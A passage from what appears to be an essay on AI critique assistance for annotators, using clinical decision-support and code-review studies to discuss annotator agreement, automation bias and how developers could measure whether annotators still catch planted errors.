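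Changing a record in response to advice doesn't always improve it, either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined the same tool and found 118 cases in which the final record completely removed a risk present in the initial notes. These were 8.0% of all cases and 12.1% of the cases that clinicians amended, which implies that clinicians amended about two thirds of all cases. Many of the initial notes may have contained no risk to remove, but a count of changes can still greatly overstate the number of dangers avoided.

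### Implications for expert annotators

The 108 physicians who rated the visits for Korom and colleagues did much the same work as expert annotators. They judged written cases on a scale, and their ratings did not affect any patient's care. OpenAI gave them training, reference examples and regular chances to ask questions, but their agreement, measured by kappa, was still below 0.3. Careful preparation alone may therefore not make expert verdicts consistent.

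Programmers and clinicians have reasons to take a critic's comments seriously, because a programmer may be called at night to fix a bug and a clinician's patient may come back sicker. Even so, many in these studies approved code without comment or didn't use good advice. Annotators have less at stake, and those who are paid by the task or have limited time for each one have an incentive to finish quickly. They may therefore check critiques less carefully than the programmers and clinicians did, although none of the studies compared the two groups.

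Annotators also rarely find out whether a verdict was right. If a platform tracks how often they agree with the critic, as Penda tracked unresolved alerts, they may learn to agree even when it is wrong.

In other respects, an annotator is in a better position than a clinician. A clinician knows things about the patient that are not in the record, but an annotator often has the same text as the critic, so she should have fewer good reasons to reject its advice. She can also judge first, read the critique afterwards, and change her verdict before anyone has acted on it. Penda's clinicians found late alerts awkward because they had already spoken to the patient.

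The best balance between precision and recall may differ too. Trębacz and colleagues want a critic for working programmers to avoid false alarms, but they accept more of them from an automated checker used only in training, where nobody has to read each one. Critique assistance falls between the two cases, because the annotator has to read every comment, as a programmer does, but her verdict goes into the training data. If she accepts a false alarm, it wastes her time and the reward model may also learn from it.

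Developers could measure these effects by hiding the critic's comments from half of their annotators, as Penda did with its alerts, and by adding a few answers with planted errors and a few known to be sound. This would show whether annotators still catch errors and reject false critiques after months of routine work.
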